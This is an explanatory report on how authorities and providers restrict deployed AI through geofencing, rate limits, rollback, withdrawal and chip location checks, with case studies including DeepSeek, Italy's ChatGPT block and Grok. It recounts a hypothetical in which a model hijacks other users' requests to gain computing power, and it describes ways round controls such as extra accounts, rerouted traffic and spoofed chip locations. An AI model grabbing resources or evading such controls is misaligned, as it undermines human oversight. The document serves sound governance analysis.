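# Geofencing, rate limits and revocation as public controls on deployed AI

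## What does it mean to geofence, rate-limit or revoke an AI system?

Geofencing, rate limits and revocation are ways of restricting an AI system that people already use. Geofencing allows or blocks the system, or one of its functions, by location. A rate limit caps how much a user, a model or a whole service may do in a given time. Revocation withdraws permission to use the system and, where technically possible, the ability to use it. Companies routinely use all three, as much for commercial reasons as for safety. They become public controls when a public authority (a government department, regulator or court with legal power over the companies involved) calls for them.

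Those firms are either providers or deployers. A provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market, while a deployer uses the system in its own work, as a hospital might use a chatbot. Several other companies operate between the two, and most of them could stop the service if they chose to or had to.

### The path of one request

Suppose a physiotherapist in Lyon types a question into an appointment app whose maker built it on Claude, a family of models from the US company Anthropic. She got the app from Apple's or Google's store, which can stop offering it. That would prevent new downloads but have much less effect on people who already have the app. South Korea used this control in February 2025 against the app of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Fortune (2025) reported that the app was no longer available in local stores, but people who had already downloaded it could still use it.

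Her internet provider carries the message onward. It can block traffic to a particular address, but encryption hides what the traffic contains. It therefore has to block a whole service, even though an authority may want to block only one model. Anyone who runs a network can also block a service for their own staff. South Korean ministries and police blocked DeepSeek on their computers that month.

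The message usually goes first to the app maker's server, which passes it to the model through an application programming interface (API), a way for one program to call another. Anthropic's paying customer is the app maker, and Anthropic may know nothing about the physiotherapist. The app maker can cut off her access without affecting other users, while Anthropic can easily cut off the app maker and therefore everyone who uses the app.

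Anthropic's *API overview* explains that every call to the interface must carry a credential. Anthropic's *Errors* lists the codes returned when a call fails a check: 401 for a problem with the key, 402 for a problem with payment, 403 for a key without permission for what it requested, and 429 for an account that has hit its rate limit. The interface is the easiest place for the developer to intervene, because cancelling a key or changing a permission requires no change to hardware. Cloudflare, a separate network company, also rejects oversized requests before they reach Anthropic's servers.

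The data centre comes next, and its operator varies. Customers can reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic operates some of these services, while Amazon and Google operate others. For Bedrock, which Amazon operates, AWS's *Data protection* describes how Amazon copies a developer's software into accounts that Amazon's team runs. The developer cannot enter these accounts or see the logs or customers' prompts. An authority that wanted a model removed from every server would therefore need Amazon, as well as Anthropic, to act.

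At the end of the path, chips read the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and compute an answer in a step called inference. Whoever owns the chips can stop renting them out or cut the power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use these owners as intermediaries to keep records on large customers, check what those customers run and, in some cases, refuse to host an unlicensed model or disable one that breaks the rules. The answer then returns along the same path, and the developer can filter it before it reaches the user. Anthropic also gives each response an identifying number so that its staff can find the exchange later.

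### The terms, and one incident

Geofencing can be based on the location of the user or of the machine. These often differ, since a user in Lyon may get an answer from chips in Virginia. Anthropic lets customers of one Amazon-based service choose the geography where inference runs, without restricting where the user is. A nationality restriction applies to people based on their citizenship, wherever they are. It is harder to enforce because an ordinary request doesn't include the user's citizenship.

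A rate limit works like a bucket that refills steadily. Each request takes some of the contents, and requests are refused when the bucket is empty. Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives the example of 60 requests a minute, which the interface may enforce as one a second, so a short burst fails even when the minute's total is low. Anthropic sets these limits for each customer organisation. Lowering a limit is called throttling.

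A suspension is a temporary stop, after which the same system may return. A rollback replaces the version in use with an earlier one. OpenAI rolled back an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, after outside testers found that the update made the model excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses this episode as its example of a reversible release.

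Withdrawal and recall are terms of EU law. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, withdrawal covers any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall goes further and covers measures to get a system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable it. The 2026 amendments left both definitions unchanged. South Korea acted against DeepSeek under its own privacy rules, but in the EU's terms it obtained a withdrawal without a recall.

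A hypothetical case shows how much these measures differ. A provider updates its hosted model on a Monday. By Thursday, police in country A find that fraud gangs there are using the new version to make thousands of calls an hour to pensioners, which the old version could not have done. In country B, an ambulance service uses the same model to sort emergency calls.

| Measure | Effect on the gangs | Speed | Who else bears the cost |
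|---|---|---|---|
| Geofence around A | Stops accounts that appear to be in A; a gang that routes its traffic through B carries on | Fast, a change of settings | Every honest user in A |
| Lower rate limit | Fewer calls from each account; a gang with many accounts loses less | Fast | Heavy users everywhere, and the ambulance service unless the provider exempts it |
| Rollback | Takes the new ability away from everyone | Fast if the provider has kept the old version ready to run | Customers whose software depends on the new version |
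| Suspension | Stops every call that uses the model | Fast | Everyone, the ambulance service included |
| Withdrawal | Keeps new gangs out; existing accounts go on working | Slow to reduce the harm | People who wanted to sign up |
| Recall | Ends use by existing customers too | Fast for a hosted model; slow where customers hold copies | All existing customers, with no promise that the system returns |

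For this incident a rollback looks best, provided that the old version lacked the ability and that nobody important has come to rely on the new one in three days. If the police had needed three months, the best choice might well be different. For a hosted model, recall and suspension are also much the same, since customers have nothing to send back and the provider just stops answering requests.

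### "Deployment corrections"

*Deployment corrections*, by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, gave the first detailed account of these tools. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published it in September 2023. A deployment correction is any restriction placed on a model after its release in response to a danger, from blocking one user to full shutdown. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act has since adopted the term. The paper was written for companies and starts from the observation that tests before release miss some dangers. Some appear only when a model interacts with real users and other software, and others arise when somebody finds a way to make an existing model more capable.

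They sorted the tools into five categories:

- User-based restrictions: blocking particular people or groups, or keeping a list of approved users who retain access when everyone else loses it.
- Access frequency limits: caps on prompts, on the calls a model makes to other software, on the number of end users, or on the number of applications that run on the model.
- Capability or feature restrictions: filtering dangerous outputs, shortening the text a model can take into account at once, preventing customers from retraining it, limiting how far it can act on its own.
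- Use case restrictions: banning the model from high-stakes work, offering narrower versions, or cutting it off from tools such as web browsing.
- Shutdown: removal from the market, powering off the machines, destroying the model and its associated data, or a moratorium on its return until an independent review approves it.

The list has no separate category for geofencing, which fits most naturally under user-based restrictions, since these include blocking by internet address. The list also omits rollback to an earlier model, which appears mainly as a fallback that lets customers keep operating while the newer model is out of use.

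The tools can be combined, as in one of the paper's hypothetical cases. A company raises the number of prompts customers may send each hour. This makes automated agents practical that used to hit the cap and stall within minutes, and some are used in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company then restores the old cap for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. In the fraud incident above, the same exemption would spare the ambulance service.

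O'Brien and colleagues also described a four-stage process adapted from how cybersecurity teams handle break-ins. In preparation, a company works out what could go wrong, sets the thresholds that trigger a response, decides who has authority to act, and agrees fallbacks with customers who cannot do without the service. During monitoring, it tests the live model, watches how people use it and separates real alarms from false ones. During execution, it first warns the relevant agencies and judges how severe the incident is, then contains the damage and looks for a repair. In the follow-up, it decides whether the model can return to service, compensates customers where appropriate and investigates the cause.

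Most of the value is probably in the preparation. Another of their cases begins between one and two in the morning, when about 15% of a model's answers stop matching the questions. An automatic threshold of 3% cuts off all but the approved customers. The fault persists for them as well, and by five o'clock the security staff have concluded that somebody has hacked the service. The chief executive is asleep. The head of the security team shuts the model down without asking anyone, because the plan already gives that person the authority. (The culprit turns out to be the model itself, which has been hijacking other users' requests to gain computing power.)

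A company may still hesitate to shut down a model, because doing so can break every product that customers have built on it and, in some industries, could lead to deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it. A competitor may also keep a similar model running and take the departing customers. A public authority can bind both firms at once, which is one of the better reasons to involve one.

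### Hosted models and open weights

Geofencing, rate limits and revocation all depend on someone still controlling access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues covered only models that users reach through an interface, and conceded that the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open models.

The difference is where the weights are kept. A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the developer or its partners control, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model and run it with enough computing power. If the maker of the physiotherapist's app had run an open-weight model on its own machines, her question would have gone from the app to those machines and back. The model's developer would have issued no key and kept no account for her or the app maker, so it could not have refused either of them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after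 release, including monitoring use, limiting rates, revoking access, updating safeguards and discontinuing the model, and notes that a developer loses each of these powers over any downloaded copy.

OpenAI could take back its GPT-4o update but not gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, as Casper and colleagues observe. They add that users can trivially switch off any filter that ships with open weights. A host can fix a closed model for everyone at once, whereas the developer of an open one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cannot guarantee that users will adopt the update. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open release one-directional, since a company can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one.

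Revocation can remove the legal permission to use an AI system, the practical ability to use it, or both. A legislature can make it illegal to use an open-weight model, but people who have copies can still run it. In EU terms, withdrawal remains possible because a website can stop offering the download, but recall would require finding every copy.

Cloud companies remain a point of control over some copies of open-weight models, because the largest models need many chips and most people who run AI at scale rent them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest in an appendix that these companies could identify who is running a harmful open model and turn it off, much as hosting firms take down the servers behind illegal websites. This would not stop copies on privately owned hardware, and it would work only after investigators had traced the harm to the right data centre.

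### When a public authority gives the order

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight. Control is the power to constrain or stop a system before or while it acts. Oversight works through policy or by reviewing what has already happened. They argue that oversight meant to prevent harm always depends on control. By this distinction, the companies that a request passes through have control, while a public authority mostly has oversight and uses orders to get one of those companies to act.

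The company relies on its contracts, and O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to write deployment corrections into their terms so that customers have agreed to them in advance. An authority needs a law, which may concern something other than the danger it is worried about. The data protection commissioner Meike Kamp moved against DeepSeek in Germany in June 2025 on the ground that it was illegally transferring users' data to China. An authority that cannot compel the firm able to impose a restriction depends on that firm's agreement. JURIST's *Germany data commissioner orders Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek* (2025) has "orders" in its headline, but its text describes a request, which the two companies then had to review before deciding whether to block the app.

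Authorities also have a harder time getting evidence. A provider can read its own logs, while a regulator starts with complaints, press reports and whatever the provider chooses to disclose. Italy's privacy regulator asked DeepSeek for information in January 2025 and gave it 20 days to reply. That is reasonable for a question about data protection but far too long for the fraud gangs, who would have made more than a million calls by then. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies supply some of the missing evidence, since they can already tell from billing and technical records how much computing a customer uses and probably whether the customer is training a model or running one.

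Someone also has to check that a restriction has taken effect. DeepSeek's app vanished from the Italian stores on 29 January 2025, and the head of the privacy regulator, Pasquale Stanzione, told ANSA (2025) that he did not know whether this "was down to us or not". A regulator in that position cannot tell whether the company complied or the app disappeared for another reason, and would have little evidence to cite if the app came back. Cloud records could help show that a customer's computing has stopped, but they would be much less useful for proving a rollback, because no one can yet confirm the finer details of what a customer runs without access to its code and data.

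Because a company cannot reverse a public order as it could its own decision to take down a model, the order has to state what would end it, and someone other than the issuing authority has to be able to hear an objection. O'Brien and colleagues wanted outside testers involved before any dangerous model returned, but they did not say who would settle a dispute over whether a capability is dangerous. Holding a hearing before the order takes effect lets the harm continue during the dispute, but holding it afterwards means a mistaken order could leave the ambulance service in country B without its software until someone finds the mistake.

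## How can an AI service be confined to certain places or people?

A provider may be ordered to keep an AI service out of a country or away from a group of people. To comply, it has to infer each user's location or nationality from signals it collects mostly for other purposes, such as billing.

### What each signal proves

| Signal | What it is evidence of | How it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the connection joins the public internet | A company's traffic may come out at an office abroad; the databases that match addresses to places go out of date |
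| Payment details | The country that issued the card or account | People who move keep their old cards; one firm may pay for staff in a dozen countries |
| Phone number | The country that issued the number, and that the user could receive a message on it | Emigrants keep their numbers, and numbers change hands |
| Identity document | Citizenship (a passport) or residence (a permit), on the date of issue | It does not show where the holder is now, or who types after the check |
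| Cloud region | Where the chips that answer are | It shows nothing about the user |
| App store country | The country setting of the store account | The setting often stays the same when its owner moves |

A user's network address and payment details often point to different countries. *State of AI* (2026), a study of requests sent through the model marketplace OpenRouter, sorts users by billing country, on the grounds that network location is typically imprecise or anonymised. Billing country can also be wrong, because some people pay through third parties and large firms put users in many countries on one account. Research on regional trends can tolerate such errors, but a provider under a legal order has to locate individual accounts correctly.

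Even a small error rate can also block more people outside the target country than in it. Suppose that 1% of a provider's million users are in country A, and that its location check finds 95% of them but wrongly places 2% of all other users there. The provider would then block 9,500 people in A and 19,800 people elsewhere. Blocking only accounts whose IP address and billing both point to A would spare most of the people elsewhere, but it would also let through anyone in A who pays with a foreign card.

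The physiotherapist in Lyon is a harder case, because Anthropic can check the app maker's network address and payment details but not hers. Only the app maker can tell that she is in France. If an authority orders the AI developer alone to set up a geofence, it will work only as well as the developer's customers enforce it.

### Location, residence, nationality and ownership

A rule against use "by China" could refer to a user's location, residence, nationality or employer. Under such a rule, a Chinese citizen who lives in Dublin, works there for the Irish subsidiary of a Chinese company and is spending the week in Tokyo could be shut out because of her nationality or her employer's parent company, but not because of her location or residence. Her network address is decent evidence of her location, her residence permit shows where she lives, her passport shows her citizenship, and the facts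 about her employer are in company registers and shareholder records.

OpenAI limits access to a list of supported countries, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on inference. Anthropic also started with location, refusing commercial customers based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Some groups still used Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere.

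In September 2025 Anthropic therefore added an ownership rule, which it explained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*. The rule bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. That includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. Anthropic argued that governments there can compel these companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that the companies could use Claude to develop competing models. The rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among others, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

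The rule is hard to apply because ownership can be partial or indirect. If a Chinese firm holds 60% of a Singapore company that holds 60% of a German one, multiplying the stakes gives 36%, yet the Chinese firm has a majority at each step. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how to count such chains, though its broader wording about control seems to cover this one. A start-up owned entirely by founders living in Beijing falls outside the 50% test because no company headquartered in China owns any of it. Whether the start-up is blocked therefore also depends on the broader wording. For the woman from Dublin, the rule would block her employer's account but apparently not a subscription she pays for herself.

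Nationality is probably the hardest of the four to establish, because the provider has to check everybody's documents to find the people it must exclude. That difficulty is part of the background to the nationality order that the US government issued against two Claude models in June 2026. Anthropic responded by suspending access to both. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies affected by the suspension.

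Cloud regions serve a different purpose from these rules, and *Beyond Training* classes them as controls for cooperative customers. A hospital that must keep patient data in one country, for example, can use them to comply. In May 2026, the survey records, Anthropic's setting for where inference runs offered only "us" or "global". Google let customers choose where it stored their prompt logs but ran some Gemini 3 services only from a global location.

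At least one study has found evidence that country lists do not work as intended. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) found that ChatGPT use in scientific papers was higher in countries where OpenAI restricts it, including China and Russia, than elsewhere. Effective restrictions would have kept it close to zero. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve", so the researchers detected its use with a classifier trained on abstracts from before ChatGPT and on versions that ChatGPT had polished. The classifier outperformed two existing detectors, including on papers that disclosed AI use.

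The gap appeared before the first major legal Chinese model became widely available, so it is unlikely to come from Chinese scientists using a domestic model. Demand might also have been so high in the restricted countries that use stayed above average even if a block reduced it. Bao and colleagues therefore compared Asian countries where English is not an official language and demand should be high everywhere, and again found more use in those with restrictions. This is fairly strong evidence that a country list did little to stop educated individuals in 2023 and 2024. It is weaker evidence about companies, which need contracts, invoices and reliable long-term service. The classifier also detects polished prose but not where it was polished, so a co-author abroad may have done some of the polishing.

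### Blocking a whole service: Italy, 2023

Italy's block of ChatGPT began with a data breach. On 20 March 2023 the Garante, the country's data protection authority, received a report that it had affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. Ten days later the regulator ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy.

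The order was based on five articles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. DataGuidance's *Italy* lists them as Articles 5 (principles of data processing), 6 (its legal basis), 8 (children's consent), 13 (what a company must tell people) and 25 (data protection by design). The Garante complained that OpenAI had not informed the people whose data it used and had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. According to Computer Weekly, the Garante also objected that children under 13 could get inappropriate answers because there was no age check.

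Strictly, then, the order concerned data, and OpenAI complied by using a geofence. The company blocked users in Italy and immediately told the regulator that it was willing to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which follows media law. It had 20 days to report on what it had done, but the two sides met sooner, on 5 April. OpenAI wrote on 6 and 7 April to offer its cooperation and to ask the regulator to lift the order. Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records the regulator's decision to reconsider because of the concrete measures the company had said it would take. A press release, Garante's *ChatGPT*, set 30 April as the deadline for those measures.

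ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (The Decoder, 2023) reported that by then users could exclude their data from training and object to other uses through a form. The investigation continued under a European task force. The block put effective pressure on OpenAI, which offered changes within about a week and met the conditions within a month. An authority can expect such a response only from a company that wants to keep its customers in the country.

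The effect on people in Italy is less clear. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, the website where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain, over the four working days from 27 March and the four from 3 April. They stopped there because 7 April was Good Friday. Leaving out some terms for weekday patterns and trends, the equation they estimated was:

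Y(i,t) = β·D(i,t) + α(i) + λ(t) + error

Y is 1 if user i did a given kind of work on day t and 0 otherwise. D is 1 for Italian users after the ban. α(i) accounts for how active that user normally is, and λ(t) for anything that affected all users that day, so β is the change in Italy minus the change in the other three countries.

For experienced programmers, the ban's estimated effect was close to zero overall, with small falls in routine work such as debugging. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce any output in the first two working days after the ban, and the quality of their work also rose. The effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky favour the explanation that ChatGPT in early 2023 made coding mistakes that beginners could not easily spot, and that fixing them took longer than writing the code would have.

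An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), had a very different main finding, that the output of Italian developers fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. The figure covers only releases, the finished versions that a programmer publishes for others to download. The average chance of a release on a given day was 2.4%, and it fell by 1.2 percentage points. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and their total activity did not change. People still cite the 50% figure as a measure of the ban's harm, but the later version replaces it, and the evidence for it was always weak.

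Neither version measures the effect of losing all AI tools, because GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, kept working in Italy, as did Claude and Google's Bard. Use of tools that hide a user's location also rose, though the 2024 paper calls its evidence on this tentative. β therefore measures how announcing a ban on one chatbot affected people who work in public over less than a week. Programmers now delegate far more of their work to AI, so a similar block today would probably disrupt their work more.

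### Blocking one function: Grok, 2026

An authority that objects to one function of an AI service may prefer to keep the rest available. In January 2026, people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, of children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the whole chatbot, and the Philippines followed.

X took a narrower approach. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer, anywhere in the world, edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also said it would geoblock the generation of images of real people in such clothing in countries where this is illegal. Reuters reporters who tested Grok in the following weeks still obtained sexualised images of themselves and their colleagues, even after telling it that the person in the photograph had not consented.

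To block a whole service, a provider has to judge only where each request comes from. To block a function it also has to judge what the request is for, and the errors add up. If it places 95% of users correctly and recognises 90% of forbidden requests, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, it stops about 86% of what it should. In Grok's case recognition looks like the weaker part. The ban on editing applied worldwide, so a mistake about the user's location cannot explain why edited images still came out. (A robotaxi company has an easier time keeping its cars inside a service area, since the function and the machine are in the same place.)

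Restricting one function doesn't affect people who use the service for something else. But a regulator can check a block on the whole service by trying to log in, whereas checking X's restriction took repeated attempts with different photographs and wording.

### Geofencing the chips

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machines, only the hardware can still be located. US export controls, which restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, give governments another reason to care where chips are. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate that smugglers took 100,000 of these advanced chips to China in 2024, with a plausible range from tens of thousands to a million.

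IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares several ways to locate a chip. Satellite positioning can be accurate to about three metres, but the signals may not get through the walls of a data centre, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. Locating a chip by its network address relies on public infrastructure that was never meant to be secure. IAPS prefers to measure delay. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, the chip answers using a key that only it holds, and the landmark times the exchange.

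Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer comes back after 12 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 6 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is at most 6 × 200 = 1,200 km from the landmark. If the chip spent some of that time preparing its answer, the true distance is shorter. A radio link could in principle be faster than fibre, so a cautious regulator can instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. That raises the limit to 1,800 km.

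Response time can prove that a chip is near a landmark but never that it is far from one. A signal can't arrive sooner than physics allows, but many things can delay it, including congestion, a roundabout route or a deliberate pause. According to IAPS, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, while between Seoul and Bratislava, some nine times as far away, it takes about 349. Under the formula, a 356-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 35,600 km of the landmark. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so this measurement doesn't rule out any location.

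A regulator has to show that a chip is outside a forbidden country by showing that it is close to a landmark somewhere else. The circle around that landmark must not cross the forbidden country's border. This is easy in most of the world, and IAPS thinks a few landmarks would be enough for each of North America, Africa and Australia. It is harder near a border. Gdańsk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a chip would have to answer a landmark in Gdańsk in under one millisecond.

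Honest owners will often fail such a test. Based on some trials with real network timings, IAPS expects that when the regulator uses the stricter vacuum speed, nearby chips will often respond too slowly, perhaps in more than half of cases. A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate a chip, but weak evidence that it was smuggled. AI Frontiers notes that an owner who deliberately slows the responses only widens the area where the chip could be, which may look suspicious. But because so many honest owners would fail, one wide area would not stand out much, and a regulator would do better to look for owners whose chips fail repeatedly.

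Systems that try to pinpoint a chip's location are easier to mislead than those that only confirm it is near a landmark. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment by Gill and colleagues that shifted a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km and had a 74% chance of escaping detection. IAPS still recommends the simpler landmark test, comparing it to a spam filter that catches careless offenders and makes evasion more expensive for the rest.

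Verifying chip locations would not cost much. IAPS estimates that a basic scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes a higher estimate to IAPS, of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher estimate is small compared with the $300 million worth of chips that, according to AI Frontiers, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in a single smuggling deal.

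*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, July 2025) gave location tracking built into chips its lowest readiness rating, reserved for technology without a working prototype. That rating is out of date for the basic location check. Transformer reported that a demonstration has since run on Nvidia's H100 chips, using ordinary rented servers as reference points, and Nvidia now has location software in large-scale use.

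### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Knowing where a chip is does not confine it. A hardware geofence would switch the chip off or slow it down outside permitted territory, much as some printers reject cartridges from another region. The US Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, does not require this. The bill states that it must not be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofencing mechanism, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of an earlier version of the bill by the campaign group CAIS Action Fund.

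The bill would require some way to check whether exported chips have been diverted. The Commerce Department could choose among inspections, statements from the companies and timed signals of the kind described above. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, and that an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips first.

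The chip industry opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking, though never in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not comment.

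The Chip Security Act is not yet law, but it is close. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The House text of the defence bill followed on 8 December and included the Act (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026). The House could vote on the defence bill within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

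In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The software combines data from the server with communication delay, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains. On 30 November 2026, shortly before Congress acted, Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory outside the United States for "neoclouds", the newer companies that rent out AI chips. The Commerce Department's export control bureau can use the results in its audits.

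Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, which chips it applies to or what happens to a company that refuses, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The software relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not on the H100. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of timed signals at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to identify a country in most places, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

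A location check also cannot show who is using the chip. A data centre in Malaysia may pass every location check while a customer in Beijing rents its machines over the internet. To identify that customer, the data centre's owner has to rely on network addresses, payment details and company registers.

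## What does limiting the rate of use achieve?

A rate limit restricts how much each account can do but leaves the service open to everybody. It works without anyone knowing where a user is.

### The arithmetic of a token bucket

Engineers call the refilling bucket behind Anthropic's limits a token bucket. It holds at most b tokens, each of which permits one request, and r new ones arrive every minute. Tokens that arrive when it is full go to waste. In T minutes, a user who starts with a full bucket can therefore make at most

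N = b + rT

requests: the b already saved up plus the rT that arrive. Shenker, Partridge and Guerin (1997), in *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service*, wrote the same bound into an internet standard for data traffic.

With a rate r of 60 requests a minute and a burst allowance b of 100, a user can send up to 100 + 60 × 60 = 3,700 requests in an hour. The user can send the first 100 at once and then one a second. Over a day the maximum is 86,500, and the initial burst makes little difference. An order that specified only "60 a minute" would leave b open, so it would not limit how many requests a user could send at once.

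A simpler rule would allow 3,600 requests in each clock hour. The hourly total is almost the same, but a user could send 3,600 requests in the minute before two o'clock and another 3,600 in the minute after. The token bucket would allow 220 in those two minutes.

These figures are for one account. With n accounts the total is n(b + rT), so 100 accounts can make 370,000 requests in an hour and 1,000 accounts can make 3.7 million. If a regulator has b and r cut to a tenth, each account can make only 370 requests in an hour, but a gang that opens ten times as many accounts can make as many requests as before. A limit per account therefore deters a gang only if accounts are hard to get. Identity checks make them harder to get. A provider can also make new accounts less useful. Anthropic starts some new customers below its standard limits and raises their limits as they build up a history, partly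 to prevent fraud. It also has a "ramp limit", which restricts how far a customer's use can rise above its recent peak from one minute to the next.

A gang can't exceed a cap on the whole service by opening more accounts, but the cap also applies to honest users. Suppose the cap is a million requests an hour, and honest users and the gang each send 900,000. If the provider picks requests at random, each side gets 500,000 answers, 44% fewer than it requested. The provider therefore needs a list of customers to serve first.

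Identity checks also have to apply to the person whose use is being limited. Anthropic's limits cover whole organisations, so the physiotherapist's appointment app counts as one customer however many people use it, and only the app maker can limit her use individually.

### What to count

A limit can apply to several things besides requests, and each can be evaded in its own way.

| What the limit counts | What it restrains | What can escape it |
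|---|---|---|
| Requests | How often a user asks | Asking for more in each request |
| Text tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes | How much text passes through the model | Text that the provider's rules leave uncounted |
| Tool actions | How often an AI agent searches, pays or sends something | One action with a large effect, such as an email to 10,000 people |
| Simultaneous copies | How much work goes on in parallel | Copies that run faster or for longer |
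| Total computing power | Everything the system does, added together | Better software that gets more out of the same chips |

The limits also interact. On the lowest of Anthropic's standard tiers, a customer of Claude Fable 5.2 can make 4,000 requests and receive 100,000 tokens of output a minute. Anyone who used all 4,000 requests would get an average of 25 tokens per answer, or about 20 words. A customer who wants answers of 1,000 tokens can have only 100 a minute, so halving the request limit would not affect that customer. The input limit also has a loophole, because text stored from an earlier request usually doesn't count. In Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million if 80% of the text comes from storage.

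For agents, which carry out tasks through other software, counting tool actions comes closest to counting harm. The provider can count the actions the model requests, even when the customer's software carries them out. Counting copies is harder than it looks, because a limit on starting agents restrains the number running only if something also limits how long they run. Anthropic's service for hosted agents, for example, accepts 300 requests a minute to create agents, sessions and similar resources. If each request started an agent that ran for two hours, 36,000 agents would be running at once.

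### Which harms shrink with volume

Losses from telephone fraud are nearly proportional to the number of calls. If one call in a thousand succeeds and the average victim loses €2,000, a gang making 3,700 calls an hour takes about €7,400 an hour, and limiting it to 370 calls reduces that to about €740. The total loss also depends on how long the gang keeps going, so halving the rate does not reduce the total if the police take twice as long to find the gang.

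Flooding a public service is different because the service has a fixed capacity. Suppose a benefits office can handle 500 appeals a day and normally gets 450. If AI tools add another 150, the backlog grows by 100 a day. Cutting the extra appeals to 50 stops the growth, so a partial limit can solve the whole problem. But many of the extra appeals may be justified, and a rate limit blocks justified and unjustified appeals alike.

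Automated attacks fall in between, since the attacker needs many attempts but perhaps only one success. If a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts, an attacker making 3,700 an hour gets through after 2.7 hours on average. Limiting the attacker to a tenth of that rate raises the average to 27 hours. This delay of about a day is valuable mainly if somebody is watching the logs.

No practical rate limit can prevent a harm that requires only one answer, such as a workable design for a biological weapon. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend output filters against dangerous biological and chemical designs, and rate limits for harms such as mass-produced misinformation.

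### What a regulator would need to see

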